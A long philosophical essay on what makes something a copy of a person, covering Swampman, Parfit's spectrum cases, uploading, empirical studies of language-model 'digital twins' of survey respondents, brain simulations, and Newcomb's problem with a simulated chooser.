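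Mallavarapu and Percy reach the opposite conclusion in a 2026 preprint, *A No-Go Theorem for Process Theories of Consciousness*. As Yoshizawa and Kanai summarise it, the argument assumes "local state sufficiency" and "causal efficacy", and concludes that consciousness can't depend on history independently of the complete present physical state. We can put the idea roughly like this:

1. What a system does next depends only on its complete physical state now and on what reaches it from outside.
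2. Consciousness makes a difference to what a system does.
3. Swampman is in the same physical state as Davidson was just before the lightning, so in the same surroundings he would do the same things.
4. If Davidson was conscious and Swampman isn't, the difference in consciousness makes no difference to what they do, which conflicts with step 2.

Physicists commonly make an assumption like the first. *Locality, Probability and the Relevance of History* (2026) illustrates it with imaginary red cubes that turn blue after a certain time. If an isolated red cube has an inherent tendency to turn blue, it will do so regardless of what happened before it became a red cube. The machines that counted 1s worked in the same way.

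The second assumption is easier to question. Davidson compared thoughts to sunburn. A burn from a lamp may be exactly like a burn from the sun, but it isn't sunburn. Sunburn still makes people wince, even though its connection with the sun adds nothing to the wincing. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on history could likewise say that consciousness has effects, but that a state without the right past could have the same effects without being conscious.

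This is convincing for a belief about Ben, because we can see why it matters which Ben she met, but much less so for the pain of a stubbed toe. An experience may take a little time, so perhaps Swampman must exist for half a second before he can feel pain. But it is hard to see why his pain should depend on what happened before he existed.

*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) defends a stricter view, that a process is a candidate for having experiences only if it makes distinctions of its own and later has to act under conditions that its earlier decisions helped to produce, all within one continuing causal history. The process may replace its parts gradually, move to new hardware, or stop and start again, provided that a physical chain carries its state forward. Reproducing the information isn't enough. But the teletransporter's radio signal from Earth to Mars is also a physical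 chain, so defenders of this view need to explain why a process can survive a move to new hardware but not teletransportation.

### Two brains and a switch

Requiring a causal link also raises the question of what counts as one. Pruss (2006), in *Identity and the Copying of Minds*, a draft whose arguments don't entirely convince him, describes a machine called the Combiner. Suppose that we can describe any brain by a long string of 0s and 1s. The Combiner takes Anna's brain, another woman's brain and a blank one:

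1. It reads the first digit from each woman's brain, destroying the parts it reads.
2. If the digits are the same, it writes that digit into the blank brain.
3. If the digits differ, it checks a switch. On setting X it writes Anna's digit, and on setting Y it writes the other woman's.
4. It repeats this for every digit.

If the women are different, setting X produces Anna's mind and setting Y produces the other woman's. People who think we can survive copying should then say that Anna survives on X but not on Y. Now suppose the other woman is Anna's exact double. The digits always agree, so the Combiner never checks the switch. The setting could just as well be written on paper in a sealed envelope. Surely an envelope that nobody opens can't determine which woman wakes up, yet the theory seems to imply that it does.

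One reply is that both brains helped to cause every digit, so the two women have merged. Pruss answers that a brain can help to cause every digit without being copied. If the other woman's brain merely supplied the machine's electricity, nobody would call the result a copy of her. He thinks what matters is whether the result would have been different if the woman had been different. On setting X, the result would have varied only with Anna.

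But he also describes a case that counts against this test. A different machine scans Anna's brain, compares it with her double's, and overwrites any digit of Anna's that differs. No digit differs, so the machine changes nothing. If her double's memories had been different, Anna would now have those instead, but a difference in her own earlier memories would not have changed the result. By the test, her memories now depend on her double's past and not on her own. Yet Anna has only had her brain scanned, and it would be absurd to say that this ended her existence.

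Pruss regards this as strong evidence against psychological theories of survival. It is less of a problem if we only ask what is a copy of what. Suppose a printer sets a page from two identical manuscripts, checking every letter against both. We can call the page a copy of either manuscript and don't have to choose between them. The difficulty comes from requiring that exactly one of the two women wakes up.

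### Only the present counts

Many writers who hope to upload their minds think that a person is a pattern. *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human* (Bamford and Danaher, 2017) quotes several of them, including Ray Kurzweil, who compares his identity to the pattern water makes as it rushes around a rock. The pattern can last for years, although the water changes constantly. But the comparison fits the view that a copy must descend from the original at least as well as it fits the view that likeness is enough. We call it the same pattern from day to day because the same rock and stream keep producing it. If an exactly similar pattern formed in another river, we would say there were two.

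Bamford and Danaher think that personal identity is in large part a social construct, which depends on a person's relationships and on what other people believe. By that standard, Swampman initially has a strong claim to be Davidson, because he has Davidson's house, job and friends, and everyone believes he is Davidson. His claim might weaken if people learned that lightning had killed Davidson and created a replica.

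Yoshizawa and Kanai remove history from the definition altogether. To the memories, beliefs and goals that make up a functional self, they add a fourth component, a sense of which contents are its own. Two systems share a functional self to the degree that these components match now, in content and in causal role. Continuity works in the same way. A system continues an earlier one if it now remembers that one's experiences and commitments as its own and uses them in its decisions, however it acquired them. They apply this to eight kinds of change:

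| What happens | Same functional self? |
|---|---|
| An agent gains memories and changes its goals over time | Less and less similar, but continuous while it still remembers that past as its own |
| It gets a new body, new senses or a new language | It can be, if contents and roles survive |
| Its memories and commitments move to a different AI model | It can be, if contents and roles survive |
| Two agents acquire equivalent contents through different histories | They can be the same |
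| Someone duplicates an agent, and the copies have different experiences | The same at first, then increasingly different |
| A new agent gets the old one's character description but none of its memories | No, only a similar character |
| An agent keeps its memories but stops using them | No |
| Someone restores an agent from a saved state | The same self as at the time of saving, without anything acquired since |

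By this definition, if two systems each held all of Guy Fawkes's memories, beliefs and goals as their own, and used them as he did, both would have the same functional self as Fawkes. This doesn't lead to Williams's contradiction, because Yoshizawa and Kanai don't claim that either system would be numerically identical to him. A system can also have a functional self based on a made-up past, and its memories of that past are still part of the self.

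They propose an experiment to test part of the account. An agent first acquires a documented history through its own interactions. Researchers then prepare two states:

- a transferred state, which is a copy of the contents that the agent acquired
- a reconstructed state, in which a third party writes the same contents in different words into an agent that never had those interactions

The researchers would then test whether the two states produce similar behaviour in matters involving the self. For example, they could remove a particular memory, or change a record to attribute a promise to someone else, and check whether the agent's later decisions change. They could also test whether the agent keeps an old commitment when doing so puts it at a disadvantage and nobody has told it to. Yoshizawa and Kanai predict that both states will produce the same pattern of behaviour.

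Nobody has yet reported a result, and even a clear one wouldn't settle whether history matters. The claim that sameness depends on present contents is a definition, as Yoshizawa and Kanai say themselves, so no experiment could refute it. If the two agents behaved differently, the four components would be missing something that affects behaviour. Matching behaviour wouldn't count against Davidson's view, since he had already granted that Swampman would behave just like him.

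The reconstructed agent isn't much like Swampman. If the third party who writes its memories takes them from the first agent's records, the second agent descends from the first by a longer route. Parfit's wide version would probably accept that route as a reliable cause. Testing likeness without descent would require the third party to invent the same history without knowing anything about it.

Yoshizawa and Kanai think that history can matter morally. They compare two agents that may both end up saying they are satisfied. One completes its project and then changes its goals for good reasons. The other's project fails, and somebody then erases its objections.

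### Luck and the predictor

Which view is right matters little in practice for Newcomb's predictor. Guessing by coin toss would get 300 choices in a row right about once in 2 × 10^90 attempts. A predictor that gets all 300 right almost certainly has information from the people it predicts, so if it contains copies of them, those copies probably descend from them.

Suppose that the predictor scans Anna in the morning and runs a simulation of her that chooses at noon, and that the real Anna chooses at one o'clock. The simulated choice can't descend from the real one, because the real one hasn't happened yet. Both choices descend from Anna as she was that morning. If a copy of a thought had to descend from the original thought, the predictor would contain a copy of the morning's Anna but no copy of her choice. This requirement seems too strict, and requiring only a common origin would be more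 sensible.

So a duplicate without descent could reason as Anna does, and there is no strong reason to think it couldn't feel what she feels. It would lack real memories of her life and, at least at first, some of her thoughts about particular people. Whether we still call it a copy depends partly on how we use the word. If a malfunctioning photocopier happened to print a page of *Hamlet*, it would have produced another token of the text, but we might hesitate to say it had copied anything.

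### Descent without likeness

The story about the library fine has the same structure as an older one by the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid. In Reid's story, a boy is flogged for robbing an orchard. He becomes an officer who remembers the flogging, and later a general who remembers being an officer but not the flogging. An unbroken chain of causes leads from the boy to the general, but the general would be a poor guide to what the boy would say or do, and nobody would call him a copy of the boy.

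Psychological continuity is a chain in which neighbouring stages of a person must be strongly alike, but the first and last need not be. Latin changed into Italian in a similar way, with children always able to talk to their parents. Parfit uses "connectedness" for the direct connections between stages, such as memories and lasting intentions. Two stages are strongly connected if they share at least half as many direct connections as most people have from one day to the next.

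Suppose, for illustration, that Anna loses 3% of her remaining links to her eight-year-old self each year. She keeps about 99.99% of them from one day to the next, so every daily step easily passes Parfit's test. At fifty, 42 years later, she has 0.97^42, or about 28%, of the original links left. She is still fully continuous with the girl but no longer strongly connected to her.

Lewis took this to an extreme with Methuselah, who according to the Bible lived for 969 years. Lewis supposed that connections fade until none are left after 137 years, an arbitrary number. If a person is a stretch of life whose parts are all connected, no person can then last longer than 137 years. On Methuselah's 300th birthday, one such person is just ending, another is just beginning, and infinitely many others are partway through, though there seems to be only one man. Lewis could still count them as one, as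 he counted merged roads. It is simpler to say that Methuselah is one very old man who has changed completely several times, but then being the same man requires little likeness between his earlier and later selves.

A copy of Methuselah has to be a copy of him at some particular age, and the same goes for Anna. If someone recorded her at forty and left the recording unchanged, then ten years later it would match Anna at forty much better than Anna herself would. A predictor that used the recording to work out what she would do at fifty would start to make mistakes, unless it also had a record of what had happened to her in between.

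Total amnesia tests whether descent is enough even for survival. Locke thought that a person couldn't survive it, but Parfit points out that character and other psychological links may remain when memory has gone. Williams imagined surgeons removing those as well. If you knew that someone was going to torture you tomorrow, you probably wouldn't feel much better on hearing that surgeons would first erase your memories and change your character. You would dread the surgery as well as the torture. Williams concluded, with some hesitation, that you would still be the person in pain as long as your brain survived.

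Suppose he is right that the old woman in the table is Anna, although she has forgotten everything and her character has changed. She is then numerically the same person as the woman who shared an office with Ben, but she isn't a copy of that woman, because she can't answer questions or follow trains of thought as that woman would. "Continuation" may be the best word for her. If a new body or machine had inherited as little of Anna's mind, we could call it a successor.

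An AI agent can also lose its past by keeping all its memory files but no longer consulting them. The files descend from the earlier agent and match its memories exactly, but they no longer affect what the agent does. Someone could check this by deleting the files and seeing whether anything changed. Yoshizawa and Kanai therefore say that the agent no longer has the same functional self. They give the example of an agent that says it likes chocolate, moves to a new model, and still says so but no longer chooses chocolate when offered several foods.

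### How much likeness is enough?

Parfit's Combined Spectrum is a long series of imaginary operations. In the first, surgeons do nothing to him. In the second, they replace a few of his cells with slightly different ones, so that he wakes up with a few of Greta Garbo's memories and a new liking for acting. In each later case they replace more cells, and the person who wakes up is less like Parfit and more like Garbo. In the last, they destroy him and build a replica of Garbo at thirty out of new matter.

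Parfit would clearly survive the first operation, and the person left after the last would clearly be someone else. If there must always be a definite answer to whether he survives, then somewhere in the series of operations, replacing just a few more cells determines whether he lives or dies. We couldn't find this point by performing the operations. At some stage the person waking up would stop claiming to be Parfit, but people can be wrong about who they are, as are patients who think they are Napoleon. Parfit finds it more plausible that in the middle cases there is no answer to whether the person is him, even if we know exactly which cells and memories have changed.

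In the table, the operations run diagonally from the replica's corner to Ben's, with descent and likeness decreasing together. This makes the conclusion easier to accept for copies than for people. Most of us find it very hard to believe that there could be no fact about whether we will be alive tomorrow. Few of us mind if there is no fact about whether a blurred photocopy with half the words missing is still a copy, and we can usually just say how much of the text has survived. How much is enough depends on what we want the copy for. A copy without Anna's childhood memories might still choose boxes exactly as she would, but it would disappoint her sister if she wanted to talk about their childhood.

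Moore and Gottlieb, in *Never forget where you came from*, describe Parfit's view that in ordinary life our connections with our future selves weaken over time, and that we have somewhat similar connections with other people through shared memories and feelings. So even Ben doesn't belong entirely in his corner of the table. After twenty years in the same office, he has started sending back the soup and tells several of Anna's stories as if they were his own.

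## How closely do existing systems reproduce particular people?

Ben picked up Anna's habits by sitting near her for twenty years. In the science-fiction story "Learning to Be Me", Greg Egan (1995) imagines a machine that learns a person in a similar way, but far more thoroughly. Everyone in the story has a small computer in their head, called a jewel, which receives the same sensory signals as the brain. A "teacher" corrects the jewel until it responds as the brain would. Usually in their twenties, people have surgeons put the jewel in control of the body and destroy the brain.

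The narrator knows that the teacher samples only certain critical neurons, and that a theorem limits the size of the resulting errors. At first he insists that the difference between a brain and a jewel lies within those errors, however small. Two months before his operation, the teacher breaks down. He finds that he can no longer control his body, and realises that he is the jewel. His thoughts had matched the brain's while the teacher corrected them, but without the corrections the two diverge.

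### What correction can achieve

If a teacher corrects a machine until it stops making mistakes, the machine agrees with the original on the training cases. Suppose a brain answers every number with the same number, so that f(x) = x, and its jewel has been trained only on 1, 2 and 3. The jewel might have learned g(x) = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) instead. The two agree on all three training numbers, but given 4, the brain answers 4 and the jewel answers 10.

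If a jewel responds correctly in 3,000 situations picked at random from Anna's ordinary life, we can be 95% confident that it would go wrong in fewer than one in 1,000 such situations. But that gives no assurance about situations her ordinary life doesn't contain, such as a shipwreck.

A teacher that compares only outputs also can't show how the jewel produces them, just as testing the sealed box couldn't reveal its second switch. Egan's teacher reveals more because it also examines some of the neurons. The narrator of "Closer", another Egan story about jewels, was deeply moved several times by books that he later learned unthinking software had written. He still switched to his own jewel at eighteen without qualms.

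### Picking out Daniel Dennett

Nobody can build a jewel, and existing imitations of particular people mostly learn from what those people have said or written. In an early example, described in *Creating a large language model of a philosopher* (2023), Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser gave the language model GPT-3 further training (fine-tuning) on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They then asked Dennett and the model the same ten questions.

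Schwitzgebel and colleagues asked 425 people to pick the human answer to each question from a set of five, four of which came from the model. The researchers expected experts on Dennett to succeed at least 80% of the time.

| Judges | Number of people | Average score | Score by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett's work | 25 | 5.1 out of 10 | 2 out of 10 |
| Readers of philosophy blogs | 302 | 4.8 out of 10 | 2 out of 10 |
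| Ordinary participants | 98 | 1.2 out of 5 | 1 out of 5 |

On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the machine's answers more often than Dennett's own. According to Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*, nobody got all ten right, and the experts had the most trouble with a question about whether humans could build a robot with beliefs and desires.

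The model could evidently write a paragraph that sounded like Dennett. But a judge had four machine answers to choose from, and one convincing answer is enough to mislead an expert, so the scores don't measure how many of the model's answers Dennett would have agreed with.

The ordinary participants had an even looser task, because they only had to find the answer of an "actual human philosopher". Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, separates fidelity to a particular person from general likeness to human beings, and points out that a chatbot playing an invented character can have the second without the first. Brunet also proposes a score for how hard a copy is to tell from the original. If a judge sees the two side by side and picks the original correctly in a fraction *a* of trials, the score is

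1 − |2a − 1|.

A stranger who can only guess is right half the time, which gives the copy a score of 1. If Anna's sister is right 95% of the time, the same copy scores 0.1. A judge who is always wrong gives it a score of 0, because reliably picking the copy requires telling the two apart. The score therefore depends on the judge and the kind of test as well as the copy, and Brunet expects strangers in short conversations to be the easiest to satisfy.

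### A thousand interviews

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known attempt to imitate ordinary people. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. The participants also filled in surveys and played five economic games for real money, and did both again two weeks later. For each person, the researchers gave a language model the interview transcript and told it to answer as that person would.

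The first version of the study reported that these simulations reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey, a widely used survey of American attitudes, 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains that researchers calculate such figures by dividing the simulation's accuracy by the person's own consistency on the same questions. If the simulation matches 68% of Anna's original answers, and she repeats 80% of them the second time, the simulation's score is 68/80, or 85%.

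A later version of the study, which uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, makes it easier to see what such a figure means. It reports how often several methods matched people's original answers:

| Method | Matching answers |
|---|---|
| Guess at random | 35% |
| Give everyone the sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Tell the model only the person's demographic details | 60.4% |
| Give the model the interview | 69.4% |
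| Give the model the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Ask the same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

Dividing by 79.5 gives the best of these simulations a score of about 92%. But always giving the most common answer, without knowing anything about the individual, would score 75%. A better measure is how much of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency the simulation closes. Before the division, the gap is 20.2 percentage points, and the simulation closes 13.5 of them, or about two-thirds.

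People's consistency isn't an upper limit either. Suppose Anna answers "yes" to a certain question nine times out of ten. Her answers on two occasions will match with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. A machine that always says "yes" will match her 90% of the time and so score 110% relative to her own consistency, even though it never reproduces her occasional "no". Aaronson's requirement that a predictor give the right odds would exclude this machine.

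Park and colleagues also looked at how the interviews helped. The transcripts contained the answer to about one survey question in ten, and gave the model a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no boss at work. Removing a random 80% of each transcript reduced accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The model appears to work much as Ben does when he predicts Anna, by combining a few telling facts with general information about people.

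Adding interview and survey answers didn't make the simulations more accurate in the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations with those answers were off from people's actual choices by 0.29 on average. Simulations with only demographic details were off by 0.27, and guessing the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28. When the same people played again, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. The simulated players chose what would earn them the most money more often than real people did.

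### Two thousand digital twins

Researchers call a model of one real individual a "digital twin", though the name somewhat overstates the resemblance. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) published *Twin-2K-500*, a public dataset for building and testing such twins. Over three sessions, they asked 2,058 Americans about 500 questions on personality, reasoning, money and other topics. In a fourth session they repeated 88 of the questions. They then gave a language model each person's answers to the other questions and had it predict the answers to those 88.

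The twins were 71.7% accurate, compared with 59.2% for random guessing and 81.7% for the people's own repeated answers. Accuracy measures how close an answer is to the person's original one, so on a seven-point scale, a twin's answer of 6 gets five-sixths of a point if the person answered 5.

Some of the mistakes are odder than that average suggests. When the researchers asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, 98.8% of the twins correctly answered 54. If Anna doesn't know the number, her twin should not know it either. About 45% of the people refused a hypothetical vaccine with a 5% risk of death that protected against a flu with a 10% risk, but only 4% of the twins did. About 45% of the people supported increasing deportations, while 74% of the twins opposed it.

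The same people then took part in a larger test. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on matters ranging from luxury goods to hiring by algorithm. In all, 1,784 people took part. Using the same measure of closeness, the researchers compared four ways of producing an answer for each person:

- random answers scored 0.629
- the model without any personal information scored 0.734
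- the model with 14 demographic facts scored 0.746
- the model with all of the person's earlier answers scored 0.748

Hundreds of answers about a person's personality, reasoning and spending thus added almost nothing to demographic facts such as age, sex, income and politics. Peng and colleagues also measured whether the twins differed from one another in the same ways people did. For example, if Anna rates privacy as more important than Ben does, Anna's twin should also rate it higher than Ben's twin does. The correlation between the twins' answers and the people's averaged 0.197, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. When the twins were given only demographic facts, it was 0.145.

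Two sets of twins can have the same average error but differ in how well they rank people. Suppose Anna rates her lack of control over her life at 2 out of 7 and Ben rates his at 4. Twins that both say 3 are each wrong by one point. Twins that say 3 and 5 are also each wrong by one point, but they put the two friends in the right order. The second pair would be more useful to someone who wanted to know which friend feels less in control.

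The researchers found that the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins were also more accurate for richer and better-educated people. On average, a twin's answers were closer to the answers the model gave without any personal information than to those of the person it was supposed to imitate.

### The average person and Anna

In a 2026 preprint, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, worked out what a twin has to get right beyond the average. They divide each answer into four parts:

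answer = everyone's average + the person's general tendency + the person's reaction to this question + noise

Suppose people rate cold soup 40 out of 100 on average. Anna tends to rate everything 5 points lower than other people, and her particular dislike of cold soup lowers her rating by another 25. Today she is in a good mood, which adds 3, so she rates it 13.

A digital twin that predicts 40 for everyone may look quite accurate if most people are near 40, but it uses no information about any particular person. Ahn and colleagues compared language models with this kind of prediction in four datasets, using the average of everyone else's answers to predict each person's answer. The average was more accurate than the language model in all four, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100.

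They used the 2,000 people who had answered some questions twice to separate Anna's lasting opinions from her moods. Noise accounted for 38.8% of the variation in answers around the average, general tendencies for 6.4%, and lasting reactions to particular questions for 54.8%. The twins captured only about a tenth of the variation due to these lasting reactions, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions captured 58% of it. Much of what distinguishes Anna's answers from other people's is therefore stable enough to predict, but the twins mostly fail to predict it.

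The twins do capture a little information about the individual. In Peng's studies, they explained only 4.44% of people's differences from the average, but this fell to almost nothing when the researchers randomly swapped twins between people. Changing the model or the instructions made little difference. Fine-tuning made the spread of answers across the whole group of twins more like that of human answers, but individual twins matched their own people less well.

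How much a weak match with individuals matters depends on the purpose. Someone predicting a town's vote needs the right total and can ignore who votes for whom. Even then, a weak match limits how much surveying the twins can replace. Suppose a pollster has a twin of everyone in the town and surveys a random sample of real people to correct the twins' average. With the usual correction, the twins reduce the number of people the pollster must survey by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's. A correlation of 0.2 reduces the number by 4%, from 1,000 to 960, and a correlation of 0.7 would reduce it by about half. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) similarly measures how much human data twins would save, not just how accurate they look.

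The results from the interviews seem to conflict with these. Park's simulations beat the most common answer by a wide margin, while in Ahn's comparison the average beat the twins:

| Test | Same answer for everyone | Twin | Same people asked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, exact matches | 59.3% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Ahn and colleagues on Twin-2K-500, closeness | 75.6% | 72.7% | 81.6% |
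| Ahn and colleagues on 18 of the 19 later studies, closeness | 76.9% | 75.8% | Not measured |

The rows differ in their questions, models and measures, so the reason for the difference is uncertain. A likely one is that Park's simulations had information much closer to the questions. Knowing what someone thinks about religion and the courts helps predict their view of the police, even after the researchers removed questions that were too similar. Ahn and colleagues found the same pattern in their data. The models did far better on ten questions about which policies people supported than on the others, where they captured almost none of people's particular reactions.

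A newer model may also have helped, though the newer models that Ahn and colleagues tried, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better than GPT-4.1 on those 18 studies. In November 2026, *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* reported a similar problem with personality tests. Models that estimated people's scores from their writing often had low average errors because their estimates stayed close to typical scores. They seemed to pick up individual differences only for certain traits, and GPT-4 did so most convincingly.

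A good twin can now predict many of a stranger's opinions better than a guess based on overall public opinion. Aaronson's argument requires a twin that can answer any question as Anna would, and nobody has shown that a twin can do this.

### Flies and mice

Digital twins copy what people say and have no parts that correspond to anyone's neurons, but some researchers model the brain itself. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a computer model of an adult fruit fly's brain, with more than 125,000 neurons connected according to a map of a real fly's wiring. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it predicted which other neurons would respond and help the fly start feeding. Experiments on living flies confirmed many of its predictions.

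The model treats neurons as simple units that differ mainly in their connections. It leaves out direct electrical links between neurons and the chemical signals that change a fly's state when it is hungry, and it doesn't learn. The fly had to die before her brain could be sliced and photographed for the map, so nobody can put her and the model in the same situation and compare them. Researchers can therefore use the model to learn how fruit flies work in general, but not to find out whether it is a copy of that fly.

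Working with mice, Eric Wang and colleagues took an approach closer to that of Egan's teacher. In a 2025 study, they recorded the activity of many thousands of neurons in the visual cortex while mice watched videos, and trained an artificial network to produce the same activity. The network could then predict the neurons' responses to new videos and to kinds of images absent from its training data. But the network models only part of the brain. It takes the mouse's running and eye movements as inputs, so it can't predict where the mouse will run next.

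The fly model has something like a brain's organisation but little of its chemistry, and the mouse model reproduces activity without copying the wiring behind it. Neither comes close to reproducing a whole animal. A human brain has several hundred thousand times as many neurons as a fly's.

### Rebuilding someone from records

Even if nobody scans Anna's brain for uploading while she is alive, enough information might remain to reconstruct her. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, calls this reconstructive uploading. The information might include medical scans, DNA, recordings, writings and the memories of people who knew her. He thinks a superintelligent AI could reconstruct much of her from these because human minds have similar structures, which rules out most of the possibilities in advance. From detailed brain images and a great deal of video, it might even build something close to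 a functional isomorph.

Whether Anna would survive in this way is a separate question. Chalmers compares the optimistic view, that she would, to waking from a long coma, and the pessimistic view, that she would not, to leaving behind a copy. If the records include a good brain scan, he regards the case as ordinary uploading with a delay. The rebuilt Anna would come from the original through the records, much as the replica on Mars comes from her through a radio signal. Chalmers writes about uploading partly in the hope that someone will one day reconstruct him, "if only to prove me wrong".

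In *How Complex Are Individual Differences?*, Gwern Branwen tries to estimate how much information it would take to reconstruct a particular person. One published estimate allows 8 bytes for each of the 10^15 connections in a human brain, or 8,000 terabytes in total. That would be enough for a model of how neurons fire and affect one another, but not of the chemistry inside them.

If Anna typed 100 words a minute for every waking minute of an 80-year life, she would produce about 2.8 billion words. At 8 bytes a word, that is 22.4 gigabytes, or about 0.022 terabytes. (Branwen's page gives 0.22, which is ten times too high.) The brain model would need 8,000 terabytes, over 350,000 times as much. If all of that data mattered, no diary could hold enough information to reproduce her.

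Branwen thinks far less may be enough, because most of what a brain contains is not unique to its owner. Anna sees, walks and understands sentences roughly as other people do, so somebody with a working model of an average brain would only need to know how Anna's differs. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has pointed out that a brain has about 10^14 connections but lives for only about 10^9 seconds, so it has far more connections to set than experiences to learn from. He concludes that much of what it learns must concern the general structure of the world, which is the same for everybody.

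Tests of memory also give much smaller numbers. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated from experiments on reading and recognising pictures that an adult retains about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. Anna's typing would take up about 180 times as much space. Genes, test scores and habits each help to predict many other facts about a person, so a reconstruction need not record everything separately. Even events that Anna has forgotten may not be a great loss. Branwen argues that if they still affect her, the effects will show in how she behaves now.

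This makes reconstruction look less hopeless, but the right billion bits can still be hard to find. Anna might write about the weather every day for sixty years and never mention what she would do if her sister asked for a loan. Landauer's figure also measures what people retain from reading and pictures, and leaves out much of what determines how Anna thinks, such as which memories tend to bring up which others.

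The twins provide a modest test of how well facts about a person predict one another. Besides language models, Ahn and colleagues tested a standard statistical method that could learn from other people's answers to the same question. Given the same records about each person, it explained 15.35% of the variation around the average in Twin-2K-500, where 61.2% of the variation is stable. Several hundred answers from each person, with a couple of thousand other people for comparison, therefore explained about a quarter of the stable variation. A lifetime of letters and video would contain much more than a few questionnaires, though Park's shortened interviews suggest that more of the same kind of material soon adds little.

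### How good does a copy have to be?

Suppose a copy of Anna agrees with her on 99% of choices, and each choice is independent of the others. The chance that the two agree on all of the next *n* choices is 0.99^n. This is about a half for 69 choices and about one in 23,000 for 1,000 choices. To have an even chance of agreeing on all 1,000, the copy would have to agree with her about 99.93% of the time.

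By this standard, people aren't good copies of themselves, although we wouldn't say that someone who changed her mind about the courts had become a different person. Park's participants repeated 79.5% of their answers after two weeks. If each answer were independent, a participant would have had a 10% chance of repeating ten answers in a row, and the best simulation without fine-tuning would have had a 4% chance of matching ten of the participant's original answers.

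Brunet therefore suggests a different standard for long periods. Two summers never have the same weather, but they can belong to the same climate. Likewise, a copy of Anna should have the right range of responses to each situation, with the right probabilities, and should diverge from her only in ways that two runs of Anna's own life from the same starting point might diverge. This is close to what Aaronson asked of a predictor whose subject is partly random. The standard is hard to check, because we can't put Anna through the same day a hundred times and count how often she takes the job.

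Choices aren't independent either, which can make a copy's errors less or more serious. A copy with one mistaken belief, say that Anna trusts her doctor, might get fifty questions about medicine wrong and everything else right. That is a smaller difference than fifty unrelated mistakes would be. But if the copy accepts a job in Oslo that Anna would have turned down, the two will soon face different choices, which can't be compared one by one. A figure of 99% also gives every choice equal weight. Anna's spouse would mind many errors about her breakfasts less than a single error about whether she would leave the marriage.

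Brunet thinks it is relatively easy to copy a person's knowledge and manner at one moment, and much harder to copy how events change that person. If so, a copy that did well this week could do badly next year, and researchers should test the same copies for much longer than two weeks.

In 2012, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel considered when two different minds should count as versions of one another. His provisional answer depends on how a mind changes rather than on the percentage of answers that match. He argued that a mind that grows smoothly enough keeps a continuity of self and can roughly understand its own changes as they happen. By this standard, an uploaded Anna could become very unlike the woman who was scanned and still be a version of her, if she changed gradually.

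The standard is vague about how much smoothness it requires, and it is more useful for judging an upload's later growth than for deciding whether the upload was accurate at the start. It also doesn't fit digital twins well, because a twin starts as a general language model and adjusts its answers when given Anna's questionnaire, rather than growing out of Anna by small steps. In Peng's tests, those adjustments were small enough that the twins still resembled the general model more than they resembled the people.

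## What would follow for choice and ethics if a prediction were a copy?

No digital twin is yet good enough to make anyone wonder whether they are the twin. But suppose Newcomb's predictor runs a full simulation of Anna, and the simulation has a mind. The simulated Anna faces two boxes and starts thinking about what to take. An hour later, the real Anna does the same. Each remembers the same morning and sees the same room, so neither can tell which of them she is. Aaronson asks anyone choosing between the boxes, "who's to say that you're not 'actually' the simulation?" If Anna is the simulation, her choice determines whether the predictor later puts money in the opaque box.

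### One chance in 1,001

Two-boxers usually rely on causal decision theory, which ranks acts by their expected effects. Suppose Anna thinks she is the simulation with probability s, and that whichever Anna she is, she wants the real Anna to end up with as much money as possible. If she is real, taking only one box costs her $1,000. If she is simulated, taking one box puts a million dollars in the real box. On average, taking one box is therefore better by

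1,000,000s − 1,000(1 − s)

dollars. This is positive whenever s is more than 1 in 1,001. At even odds, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, calculate, the advantage is $499,500. A causal decision theorist should then take one box, without believing that anyone can change the past.

Anna's chance of being the simulation isn't always obvious. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor that tosses a coin. On heads, it fills the box at random, and on tails, it simulates Anna and predicts that she will choose what the simulation chose. This predictor is right 75% of the time. Half of the games include a simulation, and in those Anna is equally likely to be the real woman or the simulated one, so her chance of being the simulation seems to be one in four. But two games contain three Annas on average, one of whom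 is simulated, which suggests one in three. Philosophers have argued for decades about a puzzle with the same structure, Sleeping Beauty, in which a woman wakes up once or twice depending on a coin toss and can't tell which awakening it is. Anna doesn't have to settle the argument, because both answers are far above 1 in 1,001.

### Would the simulated Anna care?

The sum assumes that the simulated Anna cares about the real one's winnings. In his August 2026 paper, Neal sets out what the real Anna receives in each case:

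| | You are real, and the simulation took one box | You are real, and the simulation took both | You are simulated, and the real Anna will take one box | You are simulated, and the real Anna will take both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| You take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Gain from taking one | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

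If the simulated Anna doesn't care about any of these sums, her choice doesn't matter to her, since the predictor will presumably switch her off either way. She might as well choose as if she were the real one, so causal decision theory again implies taking both boxes.

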